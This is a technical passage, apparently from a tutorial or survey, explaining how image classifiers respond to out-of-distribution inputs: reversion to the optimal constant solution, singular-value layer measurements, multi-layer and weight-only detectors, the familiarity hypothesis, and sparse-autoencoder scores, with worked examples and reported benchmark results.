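Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and assessing bias separately, through held-out data or expert knowledge. Held-out data can reveal bias only where labelled examples exist, so for unfamiliar inputs users must rely mostly on expert knowledge. Users can check for missing variance by dividing the training data into separate parts, training several networks on each, and comparing the variation between parts with the variation within them. However, each network then trains on less data, which exaggerates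 both kinds of variation. A high rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic scores is another warning sign, since the epistemic score then adds little to the ranking.

### Where epistemic scores are still useful

The case for epistemic scores is strongest when training data are scarce, because the posterior has not yet narrowed. Raina and Schmah's MNIST result fits this explanation, though their CIFAR-10 result shows that scarcity alone is not enough.

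A carefully chosen prior can also help, but it must treat inputs as far apart when they differ in ways that matter to the user. An RBF kernel on raw pixels does not do this, because pixel distance is a poor measure of content. Placing the Gaussian process on learned features is a natural compromise, but results so far are mixed. Kristiadi and colleagues tested one such method, deep kernel learning, with SVHN as the OOD data. Its AUROC was higher than an ordinary network's when the training data were CIFAR-10 (0.986 versus 0.958), but lower when they were CIFAR-100 (0.631 versus 0.788).

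Finally, an epistemic score can be combined with other signals. A range check catches extreme measurements even when all the networks make the same prediction, and a distance in feature space may catch an input that every network classifies confidently. However, combining scores does not always help. When Li and colleagues summed normalized Mahalanobis and maximum-softmax scores, the result was better for some models on images of textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Flagging every input that either of two detectors flags also produces more false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs, together they wrongly flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

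## Trace a shift through the layers

An airplane may activate networks' layers differently from a real cat even when the networks all classify it as a cat and so show no disagreement. Mechanistic methods look for such differences by following an input's representation through the layers and comparing it with the directions that each layer's weights amplify.

### What a weight matrix passes on

Let $\phi_i(x)$ be the vector of activations that enters layer $i$, and let $W_i$ be the layer's weight matrix. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular input directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$, known as right singular vectors, and a gain $s_k$ for each one. The layer multiplies the part of its input that lies along $v_k$ by $s_k$, so the squared length of its output is

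$$\lVert W_i \phi_i \rVert^2 = \sum_k s_k^2 \,(v_k^\top \phi_i)^2$$

Suppose a layer has gains of 3 and 0.3 along two input directions. An input of length 1 along the first direction produces an output with a squared length of 9, while one of the same length along the second produces 0.09. Directions with a gain of zero make up the null space, and an input's component there can be arbitrarily large without changing the layer's output. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) introduced a detector that measures this component directly.

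Training tends to build large gains in the directions that training inputs occupy. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_{W_i} \mathcal{L} = \sum_n \delta_n \, \phi_i(x_n)^\top$$

where $\delta_n$ is the gradient at the layer's output for training input $x_n$. An update therefore cannot change the layer's response to a direction perpendicular to all the current training representations. That response keeps its random starting value, or shrinks if training includes weight decay. An unfamiliar input that lies largely in such directions will usually produce a weaker output than a familiar one.

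### Reversion to the optimal constant solution

Kang and colleagues proposed that this weakening has a predictable effect on the final output. Their hypothesis is that as high-dimensional inputs become less likely under the training distribution, a network's predictions tend towards the *optimal constant solution*. This is the single output that would minimize the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

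$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Let $\pi_c$ be the share of training labels in class $c$. Under cross-entropy, the average loss of a constant prediction $p$ is $-\sum_c \pi_c \log p_c$, which is smallest when $p = \pi$. A classifier trained on 60% cats, 30% dogs and 10% horses should therefore drift towards probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With squared error, the optimal constant is the average label.

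Reversion makes a classifier less confident only if the training classes are reasonably balanced. If 95% of the training scans show healthy tissue, complete reversion on an unfamiliar scan gives "healthy" a probability of 0.95, and a detector that uses the maximum softmax probability would probably accept the scan. A detector could instead measure the distance between the prediction and $\pi$.

#### The evidence from outputs

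Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on eight datasets, using convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text.

| Training data | Shifted data | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes with synthetic corruptions | Classes |
| ImageNet (200 classes) | Artistic renditions and sketches | Classes |
| OfficeHome product images | Photographs, clip art and artworks | Classes |
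| BREEDS Living-17 and Non-living-26 | New subclasses of the same classes | Classes |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users | Classes |
| Images of skin lesions | Patients from other countries | Numbers |
| UTKFace portraits | Blurred portraits | Numbers |

They trained classifiers with cross-entropy and used a Gaussian loss for models that predict a number and its uncertainty. They used squared error for a third task, in which the network predicted the reward for choosing each class or abstaining.

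Each dataset's OOD score measures how far it has shifted from the training data. The score is the average probability that a simple classifier, trained to tell the two datasets apart, assigns to the right answer. It is 0.5 if the datasets look the same and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. As the score rose, the network's predictions moved closer to the optimal constant for all three losses, with distance measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence or squared error.

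The Gaussian models' predicted variance grew with the shift, towards the large variance of the training labels as a whole. This rules out the simpler explanation that all the outputs merely shrink towards zero, which would also bring a classifier with balanced classes closer to the optimal constant.

In all these shifts, the correct label is still one of the known ones, so the experiments test changed conditions, not new classes. The Amazon result is also weaker than it looks, because Kang and colleagues amplified the shift by keeping only misclassified reviews. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the average prediction towards the constant. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that the OOD score is flawed, since a subset of the training data with one unusual trait can score close to 1 even if the network handles it well.

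The reward experiment shows how a developer can choose what a network reverts to. The reward was 1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten balanced classes, always naming the same class gives an average reward of $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$, so abstaining is the best constant choice. As noise increased, the reward model abstained more often. An ordinary classifier, which had no output for abstaining, almost never abstained and received less reward on strongly shifted data.

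#### Three measurements inside the network

To find out why outputs revert, Kang and colleagues examined a four-layer network trained on MNIST and a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. They rotated the digits by increasing angles and added increasing amounts of noise to the photographs.

First, they compared the average squared length of each layer's output on shifted and familiar inputs:

$$R_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{OOD}\,\lVert W_i \phi_i(x) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_{train}\,\lVert W_i \phi_i(x) \rVert^2}$$

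In the later layers, this ratio fell as the shift grew, and it fell further with each layer. Second, they measured how much of a representation lies along the directions with the largest gains. If the columns of $V_{top}$ are the top right singular vectors of $W_j$, this share is

$$r_j(x) = \frac{\lVert V_{top}^\top \phi_j(x) \rVert^2}{\lVert \phi_j(x) \rVert^2}$$

It also fell as the shift grew. Third, they removed the input's signal entirely by setting $W_k\phi_k$ to zero at a late layer, so that only the biases from that layer on could produce an output. This output closely matched the optimal constant.

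The proposed mechanism is that a shifted input lies less along the directions that the weights amplify, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate, and the biases alone produce roughly the optimal constant. The same patterns appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and in smaller networks with batch normalization, layer normalization or neither.

One could test directly whether shorter activations cause the prediction to revert toward the constant by scaling a shifted input's late-layer activations up to the length typical of familiar inputs. If the prediction then moved as far from the constant as it does for a familiar input, the loss of length would explain the reversion. If it stayed near the constant, the direction of the activations would matter too.

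#### A toy network

A modest difference in each layer accumulates through the network. Suppose every layer keeps 90% of the squared length of a familiar representation but 40% of the squared length of an unfamiliar one, and the last layer turns a feature vector of length $\ell$ into a gap of $4\ell$ between two logits. Suppose also that the two training classes are balanced, so the optimal constant prediction gives each class a probability of 0.5.

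| Layers passed | ID squared length | OOD squared length | ID confidence | OOD confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 73% | 6% | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 53% | 0.4% | 0.95 | 0.56 |

Unlike the layers in this example, real layers can lengthen representations as well as shorten them, so only the ratio between the two columns is meaningful. The share they keep varies by layer and doesn't have to stay low, because what one layer keeps may be well aligned with the next. The example also leaves out hidden-layer biases, activation functions and normalization. In a residual network, a skip connection carries the whole representation forward, including the parts that the weights would suppress.

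#### What the theory proves

Kang and colleagues proved parts of their account for two-class ReLU networks without biases:

$$f(x) = W_L\,\sigma(W_{L-1} \cdots \sigma(W_1 x))$$

Here $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, labels are +1 or −1, and inputs have length at most 1. Training minimizes the exponential loss $e^{-y f(x)}$ by gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

Their first result is that familiar inputs must have long representations. Suppose the output has the right sign and a size of at least $\gamma$ on every training input. If the remaining layers can stretch a vector by a factor of at most $C_0$, the representation entering them must have length at least $\gamma / C_0$. The proposition extends this lower bound to the average length over the training distribution, minus an error that shrinks with more data.

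The main theorem concerns networks that are deeper and wider than the data require. Training gives such a network weight matrices of almost rank one, so each layer passes on little more than a single direction. If OOD representations in any one layer have an average length of at most $\epsilon$ along that direction, the final output has an average size of at most roughly $C_0\epsilon$ plus a term that depends on the depth. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that OOD representations usually have little length along this direction because training never optimizes the network on OOD inputs, but the theorem does not prove this.

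A third result covers networks with a bias $b$ at the output. The trained bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the margin points, which are the training inputs with the smallest correct output. If 60 of 100 margin points have label +1 and 40 have label −1, the sum is 20 and the bias favours +1. This agrees with the optimal constant if the margin points have the same mix of labels as the training data, but that isn't guaranteed. For example, a rare class could supply half the margin points, which would make the bias zero even though the optimal constant would still favour the common class.

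#### Where reversion fails

Kang and colleagues reported two exceptions. They made adversarial versions of MNIST digits by changing the pixels in the direction that most increases the loss. The altered digits had longer representations than the originals in every layer, and the predictions moved away from the optimal constant. A detector that flags weak signals would therefore tend to accept them. The representations are probably longer because an attack searches for changes that align with the weights.

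The other exception, which involved no attacker, was a network trained to estimate age from portraits. It reverted under blur but not under impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. The noise lengthened the representations and raised the predicted ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus strongly activate a familiar feature, so its distance from the training data does not determine how much signal survives.

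The effect can even differ between training runs. In *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, Begon and Geurts treated short feature vectors as a sign of OOD inputs for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The average AUROC was 0.92 against handwritten digits but 0.54 against Gaussian noise, with a spread of ±0.33 over three runs of the same training procedure. In at least one of those networks, noise must have produced feature vectors about as long as those from real photographs, or longer.

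### Why confidence can still rise along a ray

Reversion is compatible with the theorem of Hein and colleagues that a ReLU classifier's confidence tends to 1 as almost any input is scaled up without limit. That theorem concerns only changes in an input's length, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly studied changes in its content, and their own theorem limits its length to 1.

The toy network shows how the two effects combine. After three layers, the unfamiliar input's features have a length of 0.25, compared with 0.85 for the familiar one. Without biases, a ReLU network satisfies $f(tx) = t f(x)$ for any positive $t$, so multiplying the unfamiliar input by 3.4 makes the two lengths equal, and multiplying it by 34 makes its features ten times as long as the familiar input's. In a network with biases, the biases largely determine the features as the signal shrinks and eventually become negligible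 as it grows.

Limits on pixel values restrict $t$ but do not guarantee reversion, as Hein and colleagues showed with brightened noise images. Smoother activation functions do not necessarily help either. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) found in *Exactness at Inference* that a GELU network's output diverged in both directions, even though a single GELU unit, a smooth relative of the ReLU, flattens out on one side and grows on the other.

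Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, which removes most information about their overall magnitude. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared error. Without layer normalization, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit away from the data, but a single such layer anywhere in the network keeps it bounded for every training set. In tests on one-dimensional problems, the outputs of small ReLU networks continued in a straight line beyond the data without layer normalization and levelled off with it.

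A classifier with bounded outputs can still be confident. If the gap between two logits levels off at 10, the larger probability is 0.99995. The guarantee also depends on how training proceeds. Ziomek and colleagues show that some weight settings fit the training data equally well but have no such bound, even with layer normalization.

### How to measure a trained network

A user can repeat the layer measurements on an existing classifier without retraining it:

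1. Choose several layers from the later part of the network, where the effect was clearest, and one or two early layers for comparison. At each one, record the vector $\phi_i$ that enters the weights and the product $W_i\phi_i$, before the bias, activation function or normalization. For a convolution, treat each patch under the filter as one vector and average the squared lengths over the image.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix once. Keep enough top directions to account for, say, 90% of the sum of squared gains, then repeat with 70% and 99% to check that the conclusion doesn't depend on this choice.
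3. Run held-out ID inputs through the network as the reference. Training inputs are a poor reference because the network has fitted them. Compare inputs with the same predicted label, since some classes may naturally produce longer representations than others.
4. Apply a shift of increasing strength, such as blur, to the same held-out inputs. This keeps the mix of labels constant. Then test examples of the OOD inputs that matter, including new classes if the detector must flag them.
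5. For each input, compute the squared length of $W_i\phi_i$ divided by the reference average, and the share $r_i$. A random vector in $d$ dimensions has an average share of $k/d$ along $k$ chosen directions, so with 64 of 512 directions a share near 0.125 means no alignment at all.
6. Set the signal at a late layer to zero, run the remaining layers, and compare the output with the class shares in the training data.

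Kang and colleagues mostly compared averages over whole datasets, but a detector has to judge single inputs. Suppose the relative squared length is normally distributed in each group, with an average of 1 on ID inputs and 0.8 on OOD inputs. AUROC is 0.92 if both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.64 if both have a standard deviation of 0.4.

Measuring a vector's length right after layer normalization, before the layer's learned rescaling, is of little use because nearly all vectors have the same length at that point. The vector's product with the next weight matrix still depends on its direction, which may be why Kang and colleagues found similar patterns in normalized networks.

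#### Weights or data as the reference

The top singular directions are those a layer amplifies most, and they can differ from the directions in which familiar inputs lie. *NECO* (2023) instead uses ID data to find the directions along which features vary most. It projects an input's feature vector onto these directions and divides the projection's length by the length of the whole vector. A low ratio suggests that the input is OOD.

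The part of the features that the classifier hardly uses can also be informative. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a singular value decomposition of the last layer's weights to split the features into components that strongly affect the output and those that barely affect it. For far OOD inputs, the second group separated ID from OOD better than the complete features did. This is a reason to record what lies outside the top directions as well as the loss of signal inside them.

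That evidence may be missing if the training data cover only one kind of image, such as chest X-rays. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) argues that training on a single domain compresses the features into a few class-related directions and suppresses those that would reveal a change of domain. It proposes training the classifier to reproduce some of the structure in the features of DINOv2, which was trained on many domains. The problem would appear in the layer measurements as a shift that is visible in early layers and gone by the last.

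### What intermediate layers add

If a shift can disappear before the last layer, a detector might do better by using an earlier one. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, tested this on CLIP, DINOv2, supervised vision transformers and several other pretrained models. They passed each intermediate layer's activations through the model's own final classifier or projection and used the resulting confidence as the detection score. Single intermediate layers rarely beat the last one. This result may understate how much useful information those layers contain, because the final classifier was trained only on the last layer's features.

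Averaging the scores of several layers consistently helped CLIP but hardly helped supervised transformers, and some larger models got worse as more layers were added. To choose layers without OOD data, Meza De la Jara and colleagues computed the average score for each candidate combination on unlabelled ID images and kept the combination whose scores were most concentrated. On ImageNet, this reduced the average FPR95 of CLIP's ViT-B/16 from 42.3% to 30.7%. The improvement came mainly from textures (57.3% to 25.5%) and iNaturalist (30.7% to 16.0%), while FPR95 on the scenes in the SUN dataset rose from 37.4% to 45.6%.

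A weakness in the selection rule could explain such reversals. Concentrated ID scores are useful only if OOD scores fall elsewhere. A layer that gave every image the same score would have perfectly concentrated ID scores but couldn't distinguish OOD images from ID ones.

Other methods give each layer its own reference. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) combines features from successive convolutional blocks into a mean vector for each class and measures how closely a new image matches the nearest of these vectors. It reports AUROC gains of up to 4.41%.

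#### Follow one input from layer to layer

Scoring layers separately ignores how one leads to the next. In a follow-up, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, score the transitions. They compute the average representation $\mu_l^c$ of each class $c$ at each layer $l$ and subtract it from the input's own representation:

$$r_l(x) = z_l(x) - \mu_l^c$$

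For a new input, the final representation determines which class average to subtract. A small network trained on ID data uses each difference $r_l$ to predict the next, $r_{l+1}$. The detection score is the sum of the squared prediction errors over all layers, each divided by its typical size on ID data. Two images with similar final features can therefore get different scores if their representations differ in earlier layers.

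De la Jara and colleagues checked that these routes carry information about the individual image. When they paired one image's early representation with another's later one, prediction got worse in all 16 cases. They then removed the part of the route score that existing scores based on the final features already predicted, and added the rest to those scores. This lowered FPR95 in 131 of 152 comparisons with a strong Mahalanobis score, by 4.3 percentage points on average. Every CIFAR comparison improved, but only 55 of 76 did on ImageNet and its 200-class subset. Gains were largest for far OOD inputs and visually disruptive shifts, and failures occurred only on the hardest near OOD tests on ImageNet.

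#### Map what is typical at each layer

The weights' singular vectors can also show which class each layer's activations point to. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples, Adversarial Attacks*, build a map of an input's progress in four steps:

1. Join each layer's weights and biases into one matrix, and project the layer's input onto the matrix's top right singular vectors. This gives a short vector that keeps most of what the layer can pass on.
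2. Group the short vectors of the training inputs into clusters, and compute the probability that a new vector belongs to each cluster.
3. Convert cluster membership into class probabilities. If a cluster contains 80 cats and 20 dogs, it counts as 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". An input that belongs equally to this cluster and to one with 10% cats and 90% dogs gets 0.45 and 0.55.
4. Place the probabilities from all layers side by side to form a map. Compare it with the typical map for the predicted class, which comes from training inputs that the network classified correctly and confidently. The score is the cosine similarity, and a low value is suspicious.

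They tested the method using 13 layers of a VGG16 and 25 of a ViT-B/16, both fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The table compares the method's AUROC with that of the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

| Inputs to detect | VGG16, MSP | VGG16, map | ViT-B/16, MSP | ViT-B/16, map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 scenes | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Attack that leaves low confidence (CW) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
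| Attack that produces high confidence (PGD) | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

The maps helped little with ordinary OOD images but much more with confident adversarial ones, which are also the inputs most likely to get past a check for weak signals. An attack can change the final label more easily than it can reproduce the typical pattern for that label across every layer. However, the attacks did not target the maps, and an attacker who knew about the maps could try to imitate a typical pattern.

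The gain on ordinary OOD images may be small because the cluster probabilities are normalized to add up to one, as in a softmax. An input far from every cluster therefore still receives a full set of memberships. Capelli and colleagues' maps can show an unusual combination of clusters across layers, but not how far the input is from all of them. Keeping the total cluster density as a second score would restore that information.

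Their comparison also shows the risk of using OOD examples to weight the layers, as Lee and colleagues' multi-layer Mahalanobis detector does. On the ViT-B/16, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.99 for Places365 when it learned the weights from Places365 images, but only 0.03 when it learned them from SVHN. With the SVHN weights, it almost always scored Places365 scenes as more familiar than CIFAR-100 images.

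### Detectors that need only the weights

All these methods need ID data as a reference, which the user of a downloaded model may not have. Begon and Geurts asked how much a detector can recover from the trained network alone. Some of their scores use the last layer. They measure the angle between the features and the predicted class's weight vector $w_c$, since a well-trained network should align the two on familiar inputs.

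Other scores use batch normalization, whose stored parameters include the mean and variance of each channel over the training data. A detector can compute the same statistics for one new image and add up the squared differences from the stored values. With the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, comparing channel means detected Gaussian noise perfectly, but its AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was 0.34, worse than chance. The angle was more consistent, at 0.92 on noise and 0.88 on Tiny ImageNet. Stored channel statistics therefore help detect gross corruption but not natural photographs of new objects.

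No single score worked best everywhere, so Begon and Geurts used random noise to put most of the scores on a common scale, then added them together. The sum was rarely far behind the best individual score. The sum still needs a threshold, and without ID data the user can't tell which value would accept 95% of ID inputs. Begon and Geurts recommend collecting a few inputs once the model is in use and having a person label them as ID or OOD. If that is impossible, the user must assume something about the OOD inputs, such as what share of the incoming data they make up.

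## Identify which features respond and which are missing

The layer measurements show how much of an input's signal survives, but not which features carry it. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) argues that the maximum logit detects new classes mainly because familiar features are absent, not because the network responds to anything new.

Each feature $j$ contributes $w_{kj}h_j(x)$ to the logit of class $k$. Training gives positive weights to features that images of the class tend to activate. A fox has some of the features of a dog and lacks others, so its "dog" logit has fewer large positive terms and is lower than it would be for a dog. This happens even if no feature in the network represents foxes.

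Feature counts fit this account. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. Images from the known classes activated about 10 features above a threshold of 1, compared with only about 6 for images from the new classes. But the count does not show whether the missing features describe the object or its background.

### Blur the object and see what changes

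To find out, they used PASCAL VOC, a dataset that includes the outline of each object. They trained a classifier on eight of its classes, including dogs and trains, with extra training images from ImageNet. Seven other classes, including cats and buses, served as the new ones. The analysis had four steps:

1. Replace the pixels inside each object's outline with a heavily blurred copy, leaving the background as it was.
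2. For each feature $j$ and known class $k$, average the drop in activation over the $N_k$ images of that class, where $\tilde x_i$ is the blurred version of $x_i$:

$$OO(j,k) = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} \big(h_j(x_i) - h_j(\tilde x_i)\big)$$

3. Call the feature a *presence feature* if this score is above 0.02, since blurring the object weakens it, and an *absence feature* if the score is below −0.02. Then divide both kinds by the sign of the class weight $w_{kj}$.
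4. For a new image, take the class with the largest logit. Subtract each feature's contribution $w_{kj}h_j$ from its average contribution on known images of that class, and add up the differences within each group.

The table applies the last step to an invented example with one feature per group. The final column gives Dietterich and Guyer's totals for a real image.

| Group | Invented feature for "dog" | Weight | Activation, usual → new image | Fall in logit | Fall in the real image |
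|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Muzzle | 2 | 1.5 → 0.5 | 2.0 | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | Smooth surface | −1 | 0.2 → 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.114 |
| Negative presence | Pointed ear | −1 | 0.3 → 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.130 |
| Positive absence | Unbroken lawn | 0.5 | 0.4 → 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.050 |

The hypothesis predicts that the first two groups cause most of the fall, because they contain the features normally present or absent in the predicted class. In the real image, they account for 98% of the four groups' total. Dietterich and Guyer chose this image because it had the lowest maximum logit, so it is an extreme case. But across all 857 new-class images, positive presence features accounted for virtually all the variation in the score. For the least suspicious images, their effect changed sign because the new objects activated the predicted class's features more strongly than that class's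 own members usually did.

However, the four groups leave out neutral features, those with scores between −0.02 and 0.02. For example, a wheel feature may barely respond to dogs, so blurring a dog would leave it nearly unchanged. If a car activates that feature and the feature's weight for "dog" is negative, the "dog" logit falls because of something present in the image, but none of the four totals includes this effect. The experiment shows that missing features matter a great deal, but it may understate the role of unexpected ones. Future versions of the experiment should also report the neutral features.

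The signs of the weights also need checking. Adding the same number to a feature's weight for every class leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but can turn a negative weight positive. In Dietterich and Guyer's network, each feature's weights summed to almost zero across the classes, which gives the signs a clear meaning. This may not be true of other networks.

### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from the hypothesis and tested each one.

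They first predicted that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis score because it uses only the features relevant to each class, and it did in all five of their tests. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, later ran both scores as baselines on eight datasets of new classes. The table gives AUROCs for three of the original tests and the averages from the later study.

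| Test | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, six known and four new classes | 0.883 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100, ten known and ten new classes | 0.757 | 0.540 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-34, harder set of new classes | 0.732 | 0.515 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, later study | 0.872 | 0.740 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16, later study | 0.753 | 0.894 |

The order reverses for the vision transformer, so the prediction does not hold in general. But this is only weak evidence against the hypothesis itself, because the absence of familiar features can also move an input away from its class mean and raise its Mahalanobis distance.

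Their second prediction was that hiding part of a familiar object would make it look new. They tested this with the blurred PASCAL images. AUROC for separating known from new objects was 0.671 when both were sharp and 0.540 when only the known objects were blurred.

Third, they predicted that training on additional labelled classes would improve detection by producing more informative features. They trained one network on ten CIFAR-100 classes and another on the same ten plus 80 others, then tested both on ten classes neither had seen. The score was the maximum logit over the original ten classes. AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.886 with the extra classes. Many features also became more specialized. After training on ten classes, every feature was active on at least 20% of known images, but with the extra classes some were active on fewer than 2%.

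The third result is useful in practice, but it does not favor the familiarity hypothesis, because richer features should also help a detector that looks for novelty. Dietterich and Guyer point out that new objects still activated fewer features than known ones after the extra training. They also expect ensembles to help only modestly if all the members rely on similar familiar features. Consistent with this, the ImageNet ensemble whose members shared pretrained weights barely improved near OOD detection.

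### Hidden objects and mixed scenes

The blur experiment suggests that a detector based on logits may flag a familiar object that is partly hidden. It does not show how much of the object must be hidden before this happens, because heavy blur over the whole object is more extreme than most real occlusion. A user can measure this by covering 10%, 30% and 50% of the object in held-out images and recording the share flagged at the chosen threshold.

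The opposite failure occurs when a new object appears beside a familiar one. The familiar object activates its usual features and keeps the maximum logit high, so the detector may miss the new object. Dietterich and Guyer argued that this would happen but did not test it.

Benchmark data provide indirect evidence about which features respond. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of several datasets used as OOD data for ImageNet. In SPECIES, a collection of wildlife photographs, 57% of the images contained an object from an ImageNet class. Among the SPECIES images that a strong detector accepted as in-distribution, more than 85% did. One photograph showed a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, but a vision transformer recognized oranges in the background and accepted the image.

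Bitterwolf and colleagues treat images that contain both a familiar and an unfamiliar object as in-distribution, so they attribute failures to flag them to the benchmark rather than the detector. That is reasonable if the task is to name any familiar object, but not if the system must notice every unfamiliar one. Their figures also don't separate these mixed scenes from images whose main subject belongs to an ImageNet class, such as some mushroom images in SPECIES. A cleaner test would paste the same new object into scenes with and without a familiar one. The size of the familiar object should matter too, because smaller objects often produce smaller logits.

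Dietterich and Guyer recommend locating the objects first and scoring each one separately. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) takes a similar approach. Its network divides an image's features into several groups, or slots, which tend to cover different objects or parts. It classifies each slot and compares the resulting combination of labels with combinations from the training data. For a picture of a dog (a known class) with a shark (an unknown one), an ordinary classifier had a confidence of 52.9%. Adding up the predictions from the slots reduced this to 20.8%.

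That example is a single picture, and lower confidence helps only if the classifier stays confident on ordinary scenes with several objects. On standard ImageNet tests, the full method raised average AUROC over a strong recent detector by 2.13 percentage points with one vision transformer and by 0.71 with DINOv2. Those averages do not show how much of the gain came from mixed scenes.

### Use the features that a class ignores

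Dietterich and Guyer suggest that familiarity detection may be unavoidable when the training data contain no new classes. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that the features contain more evidence than the logit uses. Their attenuation hypothesis is that each class has small weights on features that matter mainly for other classes, so if an unfamiliar input activates those features strongly, the weights suppress the evidence before it reaches the logit.

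The detector joins the raw feature vector $h(x)$ to the vector of products $w_{kj}h_j(x)$ for the predicted class $k$, and computes the cosine similarity between the combined vector and its average over training images of that class. It then multiplies a rescaled version of this similarity by a normalized maximum logit.

In one ImageNet class, known images had an average logit of 8.96, and new images that the network assigned to the same class averaged 8.14. The combined score separated the two groups more widely, with averages of 0.647 and 0.369. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested five networks on four datasets, measuring accuracy at both labelling known images and rejecting new ones, with a threshold set on separate data. The combined score was more accurate than the maximum logit in every case. On NINCO, for example, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.641 to 0.693.

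Most of the improvement seems to come from the raw features. On a related measure that does not depend on a single threshold, the ResNet-50 scored 0.625 on NINCO with the maximum logit, 0.681 with raw features alone and 0.699 with the full method. The weighted products alone scored only 0.365, but that version also used them to choose the label, so some of the drop may come from worse classification.

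The activation pattern can also change independently of its overall strength. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) divided each image's features by their sum to remove the overall level. In two ImageNet networks, microscope images and images of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art form, produced much less consistent patterns than images of cats, dogs or cars. This may be only because the first two collections are more varied, but the result is another reason not to reduce the features to one total.

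### What a sparse autoencoder does

A list of missing features is useful to a person only if the features have recognizable meanings. Individual features often do not, because one feature can respond to several unrelated patterns. A network can represent more patterns than it has features by giving each pattern its own direction in feature space. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover those directions. It approximates a vector of activations $h$ as

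$$h \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a learned direction, and $s_i$ is the amount of it present in this input. There are usually more directions than features. An encoder computes the amounts, which together form the input's *code*, and a decoder adds up the directions, each multiplied by its amount. Training minimizes the reconstruction error while keeping most of the amounts at zero. One way to keep them at zero is to add a penalty proportional to $\sum_i |s_i|$. Another, the top-$k$ method, keeps the $k$ largest amounts and sets the rest to zero.

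Suppose the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are (3, 4). The autoencoder could reconstruct the activations exactly with 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, or with 5 of the third alone. The second solution uses one direction instead of two and has a penalty of 5 instead of 7. If the images with the largest amounts of the third direction all show spotted fur, a researcher might name that direction "spotted fur".

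Training an autoencoder does not require its directions to have simple meanings or to affect the classifier's output. Training only on ID images also does not push the autoencoder to learn a direction for a pattern absent from those images. The reconstruction error contains whatever the autoencoder cannot reproduce, but none of the three detectors below uses this error as its score.

### Three scores from sparse codes

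Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, applied a top-$k$ autoencoder to the summary vector that a ViT-B/16 produces for each image. The autoencoder had 7,680 directions, at most 128 of which were active for any image. New objects activated the main directions of their predicted class, but more weakly than genuine members of that class did. They barely activated the main directions of unrelated classes. This agrees with the familiarity hypothesis.

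Their score, however, measures that weakness only indirectly. It takes the strongest 15% of the predicted class's directions, rescales the amounts to sum to one, and computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the class average. If the average amounts are (6, 3, 1), an input with (3, 1.5, 0.5) gets a divergence of zero even though every response is half the average. An input with (2, 2, 2) gets 0.24 because its proportions differ from the average.

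Karmacharya and colleagues trained autoencoders on several layers instead of one. At each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the input's code and the average code of its predicted class, then averaged the similarities across layers. Both missing and unexpected features lower this score. Suppose the average code for "dog" is (3, 4, 0) for fur, muzzle and wheel, and a new image has the code (3, 0, 4). The similarity is 0.36. Raising muzzle to its usual value of 4 increases the similarity to 0.78, and setting wheel to 0 instead increases it to 0.60.

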